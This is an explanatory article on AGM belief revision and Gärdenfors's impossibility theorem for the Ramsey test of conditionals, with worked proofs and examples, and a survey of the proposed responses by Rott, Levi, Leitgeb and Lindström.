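# AGM belief revision, conditional sentences and repeated revision: where the theory fails and the postulates proposed to repair it

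## What AGM belief revision is

Belief revision is the branch of logic and formal epistemology that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs on accepting new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. Its leading theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985) combined Alchourrón and Makinson's work on changes in legal codes with Gärdenfors's work on the connection between conditional sentences and changes of belief. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still describes the AGM approach as the "gold standard" of the field.

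*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three beliefs: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and John and Pedro are compatriots. Someone who holds all three, and assumes that people are citizens of the country they were born in, will conclude that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If they then learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil, they must give up at least one old belief, but logic does not determine whether it should be the one about John, the one about Pedro or the one about their shared nationality. AGM sets conditions that any reasonable way of choosing should meet, but it does not determine the choice either.

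### Belief sets, expansion and revision

AGM represents what an agent believes by a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything its members logically imply. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of logical consequences of X. No real person believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so a belief set is usually read as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) credits this reading to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

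The simplest change is expansion, which adds a sentence A and removes nothing:

K + A = Cn(K ∪ {A}).

Expansion works well unless A contradicts K. A contradiction implies every sentence, so the expanded set is then the whole language and the agent believes everything. Revision, written K∗A, adds A and gives up only as much of K as consistency requires. Levi's method for revision uses a third operation, contraction, which removes a sentence without adding one. The method first contracts K so that K no longer implies "not A" (written ¬A), then expands the result by A. Most of the 1985 paper is about contraction, and its results carry over to revision through Levi's method.

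Revision also assumes that the world does not change. Suppose an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If the agent hears that there is a book on the table, it should infer that there is no magazine. If it hears instead that someone has just put a book there, it should infer nothing about the magazine. Logicians call this second kind of belief change "update" and give it different rules.

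### The postulates

There are eight AGM postulates for revision. If the language has only finitely many atomic sentences (simple statements such as "it is red", from which the others are built with "not", "and" and "or"), one sentence can sum up a whole belief set. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon used this in 1991 to reduce the eight postulates to six. The six appear below much as they do in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006). K now stands for the sentence that sums up the belief set, ⊢ for "logically implies" and ≡ for logical equivalence.

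| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| KM1 | K∗A ⊢ A | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| KM2 | If K ∧ A is consistent, then K∗A ≡ K ∧ A | If the new sentence fits the old beliefs, just add it. |
| KM3 | If A is consistent, then K∗A is consistent | A consistent input never produces a contradiction. |
| KM4 | If A ≡ B, then K∗A ≡ K∗B | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| KM5 | (K∗A) ∧ B ⊢ K∗(A ∧ B) | Revising by "A and B" yields nothing beyond what revising by A and then adding B would yield. |
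| KM6 | If (K∗A) ∧ B is consistent, then (K∗A) ∧ B is implied by K∗(A ∧ B) | If B fits the result of revising by A, revising by "A and B" yields all of that result, plus B. |

Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of KM4 is stronger because it also requires that revising logically equivalent belief sets by the same input gives equivalent results. Jin and Thielscher prefer the weaker wording in the table because the original AGM postulates contain no comparisons between belief sets.

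KM1 is the postulate of Success, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the most controversial of the basic postulates. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. This one experiment will probably not change the scientist's mind. A defender of Success can answer that revision starts only once the agent has accepted a sentence, and that the scientist has not yet accepted this one. Friedman and Halpern find this reading reasonable, but add that the theory then doesn't address the hard question of when to accept something.

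KM3 is Consistency. KM2 packs together two requirements that the original list keeps apart. Inclusion, K∗A ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {A}), forbids the agent to pick up beliefs that do not follow from the old beliefs and the new sentence together. The other half is Preservation:

if ¬A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K∗A.

Under Preservation, an agent that did not already disbelieve A gives up no beliefs on learning A. This is the clearest expression of the idea that beliefs should change as little as possible, and *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) treats it as a key and characteristic property of AGM revision. Much of the theory's trouble with conditionals comes from Preservation.

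KM5 and KM6 relate revisions of the same K by different sentences. If an agent revises by "it is red" and the result leaves open whether the animal sings, then revising instead by "it is red and it sings" must give exactly the first result with "it sings" added. Without these two postulates, an agent could make each choice independently of the others. The next result shows that they require the agent to choose as if from a single fixed ranking.

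### Plausibility orders

A possible world here assigns true or false to every atomic sentence. A plausibility order ranks all the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. The belief set K consists of the sentences true in all the most plausible worlds. The set of worlds where A is true is written [A], and its members are called A-worlds. The K-worlds are the worlds where every sentence in K is true.

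Adam Grove proved the central theorem in 1988 in terms of nested spheres, and Katsuno and Mendelzon gave the version for finite languages. For a consistent K, a revision rule satisfies KM1–KM6 exactly when there is a plausibility order, with the K-worlds and no others at the top, such that for every A

[K∗A] = the most plausible worlds in [A].

An agent who revises by A comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible A-worlds.

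Any such order obeys the postulates. The chosen worlds are all A-worlds, which gives Success. If A is true anywhere, some A-world is at least as plausible as every other A-world, which gives Consistency. If some K-worlds are A-worlds, they are the most plausible A-worlds because K-worlds are at the top of the order, so KM2 holds. Equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, which gives KM4. If some of the most plausible A-worlds are also B-worlds, no other (A ∧ B)-world is more plausible, so those worlds are exactly the most plausible (A ∧ B)-worlds, which gives KM5 and KM6.

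For the converse, we construct the order from the revision rule. In a finite language, any two worlds w and v have a sentence that is true only at those two worlds. By Success and Consistency, revising K by that sentence gives a result that allows w, v or both. We count w as at least as plausible as v when the result allows w. KM2 then makes the K-worlds the most plausible.

KM5 and KM6 make this comparison transitive. Together they imply that if some worlds allowed by K∗A are B-worlds, then K∗(A ∧ B) allows just those. Suppose u is at least as plausible as v, and v at least as plausible as w. Revision by the sentence true at exactly u, v and w must allow at least one of them. If it allows w, restricting the sentence to v and w shows that it allows v as well. If it allows v, restricting the sentence to u and v shows that it allows u. So it allows u in every case, and restricting the sentence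 to u and w shows that u is at least as plausible as w. The same argument, applied to an arbitrary A, shows that the revision rule defined by the order is the original one.

Grove's spheres carry the same information in the form of nested regions around the K-worlds, and revision by A selects the A-worlds in the smallest region that contains any. Epistemic entrenchment, Gärdenfors's ranking of sentences by how reluctant the agent would be to give them up, also carries this information.

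The theorem guarantees that every AGM revision is determined by some order, but K does not determine which one. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, an agent believes p and q, then learns that they are not both true. If it holds p more strongly, it will keep p and drop q, and if it holds q more strongly, it will keep q and drop p. The AGM postulates allow either choice, and they also allow dropping both. The order is therefore information that the belief set does not contain. An agent's belief state, written Ψ, consists of its belief set together with whatever determines how it would revise that set.

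AGM protects very little of the old beliefs when the new sentence contradicts them. Preservation protects them only from inputs that are consistent with them, and no other postulate protects them from inputs that clash. Jin and Thielscher point to full meet revision, which keeps only the new sentence and its consequences whenever that sentence contradicts K. Its plausibility order has just two levels, the K-worlds and all other worlds, yet it satisfies all six postulates. Full meet revision is also the philosopher Hans Rott's main evidence for calling it a "pure myth" that AGM rests on a principle of minimal change, which is how people often sum up the theory.

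### A revision on four worlds

Suppose a language has two atomic sentences, "it is a bird" and "it is red", about an animal seen at a distance. This gives four possible worlds. The agent believes the animal is a bird but has no view about its colour, and would still have none after learning that it was not a bird.

| World | Bird? | Red? | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | first |
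| w₂ | yes | no | first |
| w₃ | no | yes | second |
| w₄ | no | no | second |

The most plausible worlds are w₁ and w₂. "It is a bird" is true in both, and "it is red" in only one, so the belief set is Cn({bird}).

The agent now revises by "it is red". The red worlds are w₁ and w₃, and w₁ is the more plausible, so the agent comes to believe everything true at w₁, including that the animal is a red bird. It keeps its old belief, as Preservation requires, because "it is red" was consistent with everything it believed. Expansion would have given the same result.

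If the agent starts from the original order and revises by "it is not a bird" instead, the candidates are w₃ and w₄. They are tied, so the agent allows both and believes only that the animal is not a bird. Expansion would have produced a contradiction here. The agent also loses the old belief "it is a bird or it is red", because it is false at w₄.

### Conditional beliefs and the Ramsey test

An order of this kind determines both what the agent believes now and what the agent would believe on learning any given sentence. These hypothetical beliefs can be used to build a theory of conditional sentences.

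The idea goes back to a footnote in an essay of 1929 by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Two people who argue about "If p will q?" while in doubt about p are, he wrote, "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Ramsey had in mind people who are unsure whether p is true. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker extended the idea to antecedents that the agent disbelieves, where adding p means adjusting other beliefs to make room for it. Gärdenfors then put revision in the place of hypothetical adding. The result is the Ramsey test. The agent has the conditional belief A ⇒ B exactly when it would believe B after revising by A:

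A ⇒ B holds in Ψ if and only if B ∈ K∗A.

By the representation theorem, the agent has the conditional belief A ⇒ B exactly when B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. In the example, it has the conditional beliefs red ⇒ bird and ¬red ⇒ bird, because w₁ is the only most plausible red world, w₂ is the only most plausible non-red world, and bird is true in both. It has neither ¬bird ⇒ red nor ¬bird ⇒ ¬red, because the two non-bird worlds, w₃ and w₄, are tied and only one of them is red.

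The material conditional A ⊃ B, by contrast, means only "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. Because the agent believes that the animal is a bird, it is committed to both "¬bird ⊃ red" (the animal is a bird or red) and "¬bird ⊃ ¬red" (the animal is a bird or not red). Neither commitment determines what the agent would think of the animal's colour if the animal turned out not to be a bird. The agent has no opinion on that question, so it rightly holds neither of the corresponding ⇒ beliefs.

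The implication does hold in the other direction, so an agent with the conditional belief A ⇒ B also believes A ⊃ B. Chandler and Booth (2020) observe in *Revision by Conditionals* that this is the Inclusion postulate restated using the Ramsey test. If B belongs to K∗A, then by Inclusion B follows from K together with A, so A ⊃ B follows from K alone. Chandler and Booth call conditional beliefs "beliefs in material conditionals plus", where the "plus" is whatever the order adds.

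### One revision, by a sentence without conditionals

The 1985 theory covers one revision of a belief set by one sentence, and that sentence contains no ⇒. Friedman and Halpern say that the intuitions behind the theory concern one-step revision. The form of the postulates supports them. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* notes that wherever the revision symbol occurs more than once in a postulate, the belief set on its left is the same each time. In the bird example, the theorem implies that the agent allows only w₁ after learning "it is red". It does not determine how the agent should then rank w₂, w₃ and w₄, and without that ranking we cannot work out how the agent should respond to the next piece of news.

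The restriction on the language matters just as much. So far A ⇒ B has only described how the agent is disposed to revise its beliefs. If the agent can also believe the conditional, so that it is a member of K alongside "it is a bird", the Ramsey test and Preservation conflict.

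## Why conditionals cannot simply be added to belief sets

People assert conditionals, doubt them and learn them from others, much as they do with sentences about birds and colours. The obvious way to make room for this in AGM is to add "if A, then B" to the language as one more kind of sentence, and to let the Ramsey test decide which of these sentences an agent believes. For every belief set K and all sentences A and B,

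A ⇒ B ∈ K if and only if B ∈ K∗A.

Because A ⇒ B is now a belief, every postulate about K applies to it too. In *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986), Peter Gärdenfors proved that this leads to a contradiction in all but trivial cases.

The Ramsey test is not plausible for every conditional. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, consider someone who believes that Oswald, acting alone, killed Kennedy. This person accepts "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else did", because on learning that Oswald was innocent they would still believe that somebody shot the president. They do not accept "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, then someone else would have". Yet the Ramsey test treats the two sentences alike, since both require revising by the belief that Oswald did not kill Kennedy. Lindström and Rabinowicz call the first sentence an epistemic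 conditional, which expresses how the speaker would change their beliefs, and the second an ontic conditional, which makes a claim about how the world would have gone. Gärdenfors's theorem is a problem even for epistemic conditionals, where the Ramsey test works best.

### The theorem and its proof

Lindström, in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, states the theorem with four assumptions besides the Ramsey test:

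- **Success:** A ∈ K∗A.
- **Consistency:** if K and A are each consistent, then K∗A is consistent.
- **Preservation:** if ¬A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K∗A.
- **Non-triviality:** there are two sentences P and Q and three consistent belief sets G, H and K such that G contains P and is consistent with ¬Q, H contains Q and is consistent with ¬P, and K includes both G and H.

No revision rule satisfies all of these together with the Ramsey test. The first three are AGM postulates, though Consistency is slightly weaker here than KM3. The proof does not use KM5 or KM6, which force the agent to choose from a single ranking.

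The first half of the proof derives a property called monotonicity from the Ramsey test alone: if G ⊆ K, then G∗A ⊆ K∗A.

1. Suppose that G ⊆ K and that B ∈ G∗A.
2. By the Ramsey test, A ⇒ B ∈ G.
3. Since G ⊆ K, A ⇒ B ∈ K.
4. By the Ramsey test in the other direction, B ∈ K∗A.

B was an arbitrary member of G∗A, so every member of G∗A is also in K∗A. Only step 3 depends on conditionals being members of belief sets.

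The second half applies monotonicity to the three sets given by Non-triviality. Let A be the sentence ¬P ∨ ¬Q, meaning "not both P and Q".

1. G is consistent with ¬Q, and ¬Q implies A, so G is consistent with A. By Preservation, P ∈ G∗A.
2. In the same way, H is consistent with A, so Q ∈ H∗A.
3. G and H are both subsets of K, so by monotonicity P and Q both belong to K∗A.
4. By Success, A belongs to K∗A as well. But A, P and Q cannot all be true, so K∗A is inconsistent.
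5. K and A are each consistent, so by Consistency K∗A is consistent. This contradicts step 4.

Lindström and Rabinowicz illustrate the proof with an agent who has no opinion about the weather in Uppsala or Lund. Let P be "It is raining in Uppsala" and Q be "It is snowing in Lund". G, H and K are the belief sets the agent would reach on learning P, on learning Q, and on learning both. In each case the agent then learns that P and Q are not both true.

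| Belief set | What the agent has learned | What it believes after learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| G | Rain in Uppsala | Rain in Uppsala, no snow in Lund |
| H | Snow in Lund | Snow in Lund, no rain in Uppsala |
| K | Rain in Uppsala and snow in Lund | At most one of the two |

All three reactions are reasonable. In the first two rows the news is consistent with the old beliefs, so the agent keeps them and draws a conclusion about the other city. In the third row the news contradicts what the agent believed, so it must give up at least one belief. Monotonicity would require it to keep both, because for each belief there is a smaller belief set from which the agent would have kept it.

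### The assumption that looks harmless

Lindström describes non-triviality as "far from innocuous", and the conditionals in the weather example show why. The condition itself seems to require only that an agent could learn one thing, or another, or both.

An agent with belief set G would still believe that it is raining in Uppsala after learning "not both", so by the Ramsey test G contains "if not both, then it is raining in Uppsala". Similarly, H contains "if not both, then it is snowing in Lund". K cannot contain both conditionals, since an agent that held both would end up with inconsistent beliefs on learning "not both". An agent that moves from G or H to K keeps all its beliefs without ⇒, but in at least one case it loses a conditional. The proof requires K to include every sentence in G and H, conditionals as well.

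Avoiding the theorem by dropping Non-triviality is difficult within AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Defeasible Reasoning* gives a version that assumes instead that expanding a belief set always yields another belief set. If K₀ is a belief set that leaves P and Q open, then K₀ + P, K₀ + Q and K₀ + (P ∧ Q) are three sets of the required kind. Expansion removes nothing, so the third set contains every sentence in the other two, including conditionals. KM2 leads to the same sets, because it equates revision with expansion whenever the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs. An agent that starts with K₀ and obeys KM2 for all its beliefs, including conditional ones, would reach these sets by learning P, Q, or both.

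### Why monotonicity is implausible in itself

Monotonicity would be a strange requirement even if it conflicted with nothing else. It requires an agent that gains beliefs without giving any up to still draw every conclusion from a new piece of information that it would have drawn before. The added beliefs could lead to further conclusions but could never block an old one.

In Lindström's example, an agent accepts the conditional that if a storm comes tomorrow, an old oak will survive it. The agent then discovers that the oak is full of termites. This contradicts none of its beliefs, and we may suppose that it keeps all its factual beliefs, but it will probably give up the conditional. Before the discovery, news of a storm would have left the agent believing that the oak would survive, but now it would not, even though the agent has more factual beliefs than before.

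The example describes ordinary reasoning convincingly but does not fit AGM quite as neatly as it first appears to. Suppose that, before the agent knew about the termites, learning that a storm was coming would have left it with no view about them. KM6 then requires that, if it had learned of the storm and the termites together, it would have believed that the oak would stand. So an AGM agent that would doubt the oak's survival on learning both must be disposed to conclude from a storm warning that the tree has no termites, which is an odd inference.

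Perhaps the agent assumed all along that the tree was sound. If so, the termites contradict an old belief, so the new belief set does not include the old one and monotonicity does not apply. Lindström and Rabinowicz resist this reading in a similar case, where someone expects a match to light when struck and then learns that a man with a fire extinguisher is hiding nearby. They write that the person had never considered such a possibility and so never needed to exclude it. This fairly describes the person's mind, but it does not remove the difficulty with KM6.

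The weather example avoids this problem. If an agent believes it is raining in Uppsala and then learns that the two weather reports are not both true, it does conclude that it is not snowing in Lund. If it had already learned that it is snowing in Lund, it would have a reason to respond differently. So monotonicity can fail in a case that fits all the AGM postulates, and the oak example shows that such failures are common in everyday reasoning.

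### Giving up a belief can add a conditional

Contraction conflicts with the Ramsey test by a shorter argument. AGM requires that contraction never produce new beliefs. If K ÷ A is the result of removing A from K, then

K ÷ A ⊆ K.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision gives an example in which an agent comes to accept a conditional by giving up a belief. Suppose the agent believes that John has a severe intellectual disability, and for that reason would not conclude that he understood English even on learning that he had lived in London for thirty years. By the Ramsey test, the agent does not accept "If John has lived in London for thirty years, then he understands English". If the agent then gives up its belief about the disability without replacing it, it would draw the usual conclusion about someone who had lived in London for that long, so it now accepts the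 conditional.

This argument relies only on the fact that an agent may hold a conditional partly because it lacks some other belief, and uses neither Preservation nor Non-triviality. The agent can lose the conditional when it acquires that belief, as with the oak, and can gain the conditional when it gives the belief up, as with John.

The problem becomes total if the agent also accepts the negation of every conditional that fails the test:

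¬(A ⇒ B) ∈ K if and only if B ∉ K∗A.

Lindström and Rabinowicz show that no consistent belief set can then be a proper subset of another, a result they credit to Gärdenfors and colleagues (1990). The proof needs only the assumption that revising by a tautology ⊤, a sentence true in every possible world, changes nothing. Suppose that G and K are consistent belief sets with G ⊆ K, and that some sentence B is in K but not in G. Since G∗⊤ = G, B is not in G∗⊤, so ¬(⊤ ⇒ B) is in G and therefore in K. Since K is consistent, it follows that B is not in K∗⊤. But K∗⊤ = K, which contradicts the assumption that B is in K.

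The sentence ¬(⊤ ⇒ B) amounts to "I do not believe B", so an agent that comes to believe B has to stop accepting that sentence. With sentences like this in the belief set, any change from one consistent belief set to another both adds and removes sentences. So expansion either changes nothing or produces a contradiction, and a contraction that satisfies K ÷ A ⊆ K cannot remove anything from a consistent belief set.

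### Weaker tests and other logics

The Ramsey test may be too permissive. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining in Uppsala and that it is snowing in Lund. By Preservation, revising by something it already believes leaves both beliefs in place, so the test makes it accept "If it is raining in Uppsala, then it is snowing in Lund". Most people would want some connection between the two before accepting that conditional. In *Variations on the Ramsey test*, Gärdenfors (1987) regarded this consequence as unacceptable and formulated several weaker tests that avoid it. Most of them still imply a weaker form of monotonicity, which is enough to bring the conflict back.

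One of the weaker tests applies the Ramsey test to A ⇒ B only when the agent does not already believe "A or B". An agent that believes A and B also believes "A or B", so the restricted test no longer makes it accept A ⇒ B. The restriction also blocks the proof above, where P was already in G. "A or P" was therefore in G too, so the restricted test could not put A ⇒ P into G.

A different choice of sentences restores the contradiction. Take an agent that has no view about whether an animal is a bird or whether it is red, and call its belief set K₀. Let

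- G = K₀ + (bird ∨ red),
- H = K₀ + (bird ∨ ¬red),
- K = K₀ + bird.

"It is a bird" implies both disjunctions, so K includes G and H. We then revise each set by "it is not a bird".

G is consistent with ¬bird, so by Preservation the agent keeps "it is a bird or it is red". This and ¬bird imply red, so red ∈ G∗¬bird. The restricted test applies because "it is not a bird or it is red" is not in G, so ¬bird ⇒ red is in G, and therefore in K. The test also applies to K, since an agent that believes only that the animal is a bird does not believe "it is not a bird or it is red". So red ∈ K∗¬bird. The same argument from H gives ¬red ∈ K∗¬bird, so K∗¬bird is inconsistent, although K and ¬bird are each consistent.

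An agent that believes the animal is a bird is committed to both ¬bird ⊃ red and ¬bird ⊃ ¬red. In G and H, where the agent leaves open that the animal is not a bird, each of these commitments supports a real conditional belief. If K must inherit every conditional in G and H, it inherits two that contradict each other about a possibility on which the agent has no view.

Another way to weaken the assumptions is to replace classical logic, in which adding premises never removes a conclusion, with a non-monotonic logic, in which it can. For example, one may infer "it can fly" from "it is a bird", and withdraw the inference on learning that the bird is a penguin. This change does not remove the trouble, even though the trouble comes from conclusions that ought to lapse and do not. Makinson (1990), in *The Gärdenfors impossibility theorem in non-monotonic contexts*, proved that a version of the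 theorem still holds. The first half of Gärdenfors's proof gives some idea why. The four steps from the Ramsey test to monotonicity use only membership and inclusion between sets, so they hold whichever logic the belief sets are closed under.

Gärdenfors concluded from the theorem that "we must give up either the Ramsey test or the preservation condition" (*Knowledge in Flux*, 1988, quoted by Lindström). *Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results* (2008) calls this conclusion unwarranted and attributes it to a methodological error. Others accept the theorem but question a further assumption, such as that belief sets should contain conditionals at all. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (2010) classifies the logically possible ways to avoid the conflict.

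## Ways to keep both conditionals and belief revision

Gärdenfors's theorem shows that its assumptions cannot all be true, but not which one is false. Leitgeb and Segerberg (2007) compare it with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gärdenfors thought that either the Ramsey test or Preservation had to be given up, but Hannes Leitgeb denies this in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*. Several proposals keep both principles and instead change either the account of what a conditional is or the range of sentences that the AGM postulates cover.

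A factual sentence contains no ⇒. A flat conditional has factual sentences on both sides of its ⇒, and a nested conditional has another conditional inside it.

### Giving up the Ramsey test

Without the Ramsey test, we can no longer infer "A ⇒ B is in G" from "B is in G∗A", so monotonicity no longer follows and the proof fails. AGM itself is unchanged. However, conditionals then need some other rule of acceptance, and most of the weakened Ramsey tests bring the conflict back. Chandler, in *Preservation, Commutativity and Modus Ponens*, mentions one weakening by Lindström and Rabinowicz that avoids the conflict, but only by placing extremely stringent conditions on beliefs about conditionals.

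Levi (1988), in *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, argued that this solution misses the source of the trouble, because Preservation also fails for sentences about possibility. Let ◇A mean that, for all the agent believes, A may be true. An agent with no opinion on whether it is raining in Uppsala accepts ◇¬rain. On learning that it is raining, the agent must reject ◇¬rain, even though the news was consistent with everything it believed about the weather. In the same way, an agent must stop accepting "I do not believe B" on coming to believe B. The argument uses neither a conditional nor the Ramsey test. An opponent can answer that sentences with ◇ do not belong in belief sets. But the opponent can then say the same about conditionals, which blocks Gärdenfors's proof without giving up the Ramsey test.

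### Giving up Preservation for conditionals

Most proposals to weaken Preservation keep it for factual sentences and drop it for conditionals. The proof applies Preservation only to P and Q, which are both factual, so those steps remain valid. But the weakening removes the reason to expect a single belief set K that includes everything in G and everything in H. If an agent that believes P can lose a conditional on learning Q, then its beliefs after learning both need not include all of G.

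In 2011 Hans Rott tested Preservation against explicit rules for repeated revision. Each rule specifies how a revision changes the agent's whole plausibility order, so the Ramsey test determines every conditional belief, including nested ones, before and after each revision. Rott could then check whether Preservation holds instead of assuming it.

One rule of this kind moves the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true to the top and keeps the order of all the others the same. Suppose the weather agent starts with all four worlds tied. It can use this rule in three ways to reach the belief that it is raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund.

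| What the agent learns | Its order afterwards, most plausible first | What it would believe on learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, then snow | both; rain only; snow only and neither (tied) | Rain, no snow |
| Snow, then rain | both; snow only; rain only and neither (tied) | Snow, no rain |
| "Rain and snow" at once | both; the other three (tied) | Only that they are not both true |

The factual beliefs are the same in all three rows, and the agent never loses a flat conditional from one row to the next. When the news is consistent with the agent's beliefs, this rule only breaks ties among the most plausible worlds. For any sentence A, the most plausible A-worlds after the revision were therefore among the most plausible A-worlds before it, so whatever was true in all the earlier ones is true in all the later ones. Preservation for flat conditionals therefore holds together with the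 Ramsey test. The theorem does not apply, because no row contains both "if not both, then rain" and "if not both, then snow". Rott found that two of the four most natural rules for repeated revision satisfy both principles in this way.

The combination fails for nested conditionals. Let K₀ be the agent's initial state, and let G and H be the states it reaches from K₀ after learning of the rain and of the snow, respectively.

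1. On learning of the snow, the agent would reach H, which contains "not both ⇒ snow". By the Ramsey test, K₀ contains "snow ⇒ (not both ⇒ snow)".
2. Suppose the agent learns of the rain instead. It reaches G, which contains "not both ⇒ rain".
3. If it then learned of the snow, Preservation for flat conditionals would require it to keep "not both ⇒ rain".
4. It could not then hold "not both ⇒ snow" as well, since on learning "not both" it would have inconsistent beliefs.
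5. So, by the Ramsey test, G does not contain "snow ⇒ (not both ⇒ snow)".

K₀ contained that nested conditional, and the news of rain was consistent with K₀, so the revision violated Preservation. Any rule that satisfies the AGM postulates for factual sentences and Preservation for flat conditionals, not just the rule behind the table, must violate Preservation for nested conditionals.

Rott concluded that it was a mistake to expect Preservation to hold for nested conditionals. A defender of Preservation may object that an agent should not give up a belief without evidence against it. But "snow ⇒ (not both ⇒ snow)" describes how the agent would respond if the snow were the first thing it heard, and the agent is no longer in that position once it has heard about the rain.

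### Restricting the postulates to factual sentences

At least one postulate besides Preservation causes trouble when it covers conditionals. David Etlin showed this in *The Problem of Noncounterfactual Conditionals* (2009), and Chandler sets out the argument. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of three urns, A, B and C, and the agent's belief set K rules out none of them.

1. If the agent learns "A or B", it will accept "if not A, then B". If it learns "A or C", it will accept "if not A, then C".
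2. Inclusion allows an agent to acquire only what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence. If it covers conditionals, "if not A, then B" must follow from K and "A or B", and "if not A, then C" must follow from K and "A or C".
3. "The prize is in A" implies both disjunctions, so in a logic where extra premises never cancel a conclusion, both conditionals follow from K and A.
4. If the two conditionals contradict each other, K is inconsistent with A, although K left A open.

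The argument applies Preservation only to factual sentences, so those who treat the two conditionals as contradictory must also restrict Inclusion or change the logic. *Conditionals in reasoning* (2009) replaces classical logic with a weaker, non-monotonic one whose conditional satisfies the Ramsey test. This is consistent with Makinson's finding that a non-monotonic logic alone does not help. His version of the theorem still assumes that some belief sets contain everything in others, including their conditionals, and a logic of this kind can remove the reason for that assumption.

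Restricting Inclusion has an independent justification. An agent that believes "A or B" only because it believes A has no reason to accept "if not A, then B". The conditional therefore does not follow from the disjunction, even though an agent with no view about A will come to accept the conditional on learning the disjunction.

Laura Giordano, Valentina Gliozzi and Nicola Olivetti proposed restricting some AGM postulates to the non-conditional sentences an agent accepts. The Ramsey test still implies monotonicity for sets that contain conditionals, but the postulates no longer yield two such sets where one includes the other, so there is nothing to apply monotonicity to.

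The Ramsey test also turns the restricted postulates into axioms of a conditional logic. In these axioms A, B and C are factual, and ⊤ ⇒ B again means that the agent already believes B.

| Postulate | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Success | A ⇒ A |
| Consistency | ¬(A ⇒ ⊥), where A is consistent and ⊥ is a contradiction |
| KM5 | ((A ∧ C) ⇒ B) ⊃ (A ⇒ (C ⊃ B)) |
| KM6 | ((A ⇒ B) ∧ ¬(A ⇒ ¬C)) ⊃ ((A ∧ C) ⇒ B) |

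If A is a tautology, the KM5 axiom becomes Inclusion in its Ramsey-test form, and the KM6 axiom becomes Preservation, under which an agent that believes B and does not disbelieve C accepts C ⇒ B. Both axioms then constrain only what a single belief state contains. The main weakness of the approach is that they don't constrain how the agent's conditional beliefs should change when it learns something.

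### Denying that conditionals are true or false

In his own solution, Levi argues that the postulates should apply only to factual sentences. On his view, a belief set determines what the agent treats as seriously possible, and only sentences that are true or false belong in it. Conditionals are neither true nor false, because someone who says "if A, then B" is judging B by their beliefs as revised by A. They are not describing their own state of mind, since such a description would be true or false.

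Levi supports this with an argument about error. Agents regard their present beliefs as true, so they should never deliberately replace one with its negation. Yet an agent that learns it is raining replaces ◇¬rain with ¬◇¬rain. If these sentences had truth values, the agent would be deliberately replacing a sentence it regards as true with one it regards as false. Levi concludes that they have none, and he says the same of conditionals.

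The proof of monotonicity then fails at its third step, because A ⇒ B was never in G and so cannot pass to K on the grounds that G is a subset of K. Levi keeps the Ramsey test as a test of whether a conditional is acceptable, and keeps Preservation for belief sets. He allows a second set that also contains the accepted conditionals, but the agent never revises this set directly and instead recomputes it from its factual beliefs after each change. In Leitgeb's preferred solution, which is similar, conditionals describe nothing and have only the inferential role that the Ramsey test gives them. He constructs models in which both the Ramsey test and Preservation hold.

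Nested conditionals are the main difficulty for this view, and Gärdenfors considered its failure to handle them a serious objection. If a conditional is never an object of belief, an agent cannot revise by one, so the Ramsey test cannot be applied when one conditional is the antecedent of another. A conditional in the consequent is less of a problem. To assess A ⇒ (B ⇒ C), Levi has the agent revise by A, then by B, and check whether it now believes C. Revising by B may make the agent give up A, so he also allows a reading on which it must keep A. On that reading, A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) is acceptable exactly when (A ∧ B) ⇒ C is, an equivalence called Import-Export. Boutilier, in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, later gave acceptance conditions for all conditionals nested in this way.

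To evaluate (A ⇒ B) ⇒ (C ⇒ D), the agent would have to change its factual beliefs so that A ⇒ B became acceptable. There may be many ways to do this, and Levi doubts that any one is uniquely right. Gärdenfors's example, borrowed from Bas van Fraassen, was that if a vase breaks when dropped on the floor, then it breaks when thrown against the wall. Levi replies that both halves attribute a disposition to the vase, much as "it is fragile" does. Such claims are true or false, so the sentence is a flat conditional. He also points out that Gärdenfors had given no acceptance conditions for the negations of conditionals.

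The reply works for the vase but is harder to extend to other conditionals. Some conditionals that people accept on someone else's word do not report an object's disposition, and if conditionals are not beliefs, learning one cannot be an ordinary case of revision.

### Letting a conditional change its meaning

Lindström holds that conditionals are true or false, but that what a conditional expresses depends on the belief state of the person who uses it. In his example, one speaker knows that Bizet was French but doesn't know Verdi's nationality, and can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French". Another knows that Verdi was Italian but doesn't know Bizet's nationality, and can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian". If the conditionals had fixed meanings, the two speakers would seem to disagree.

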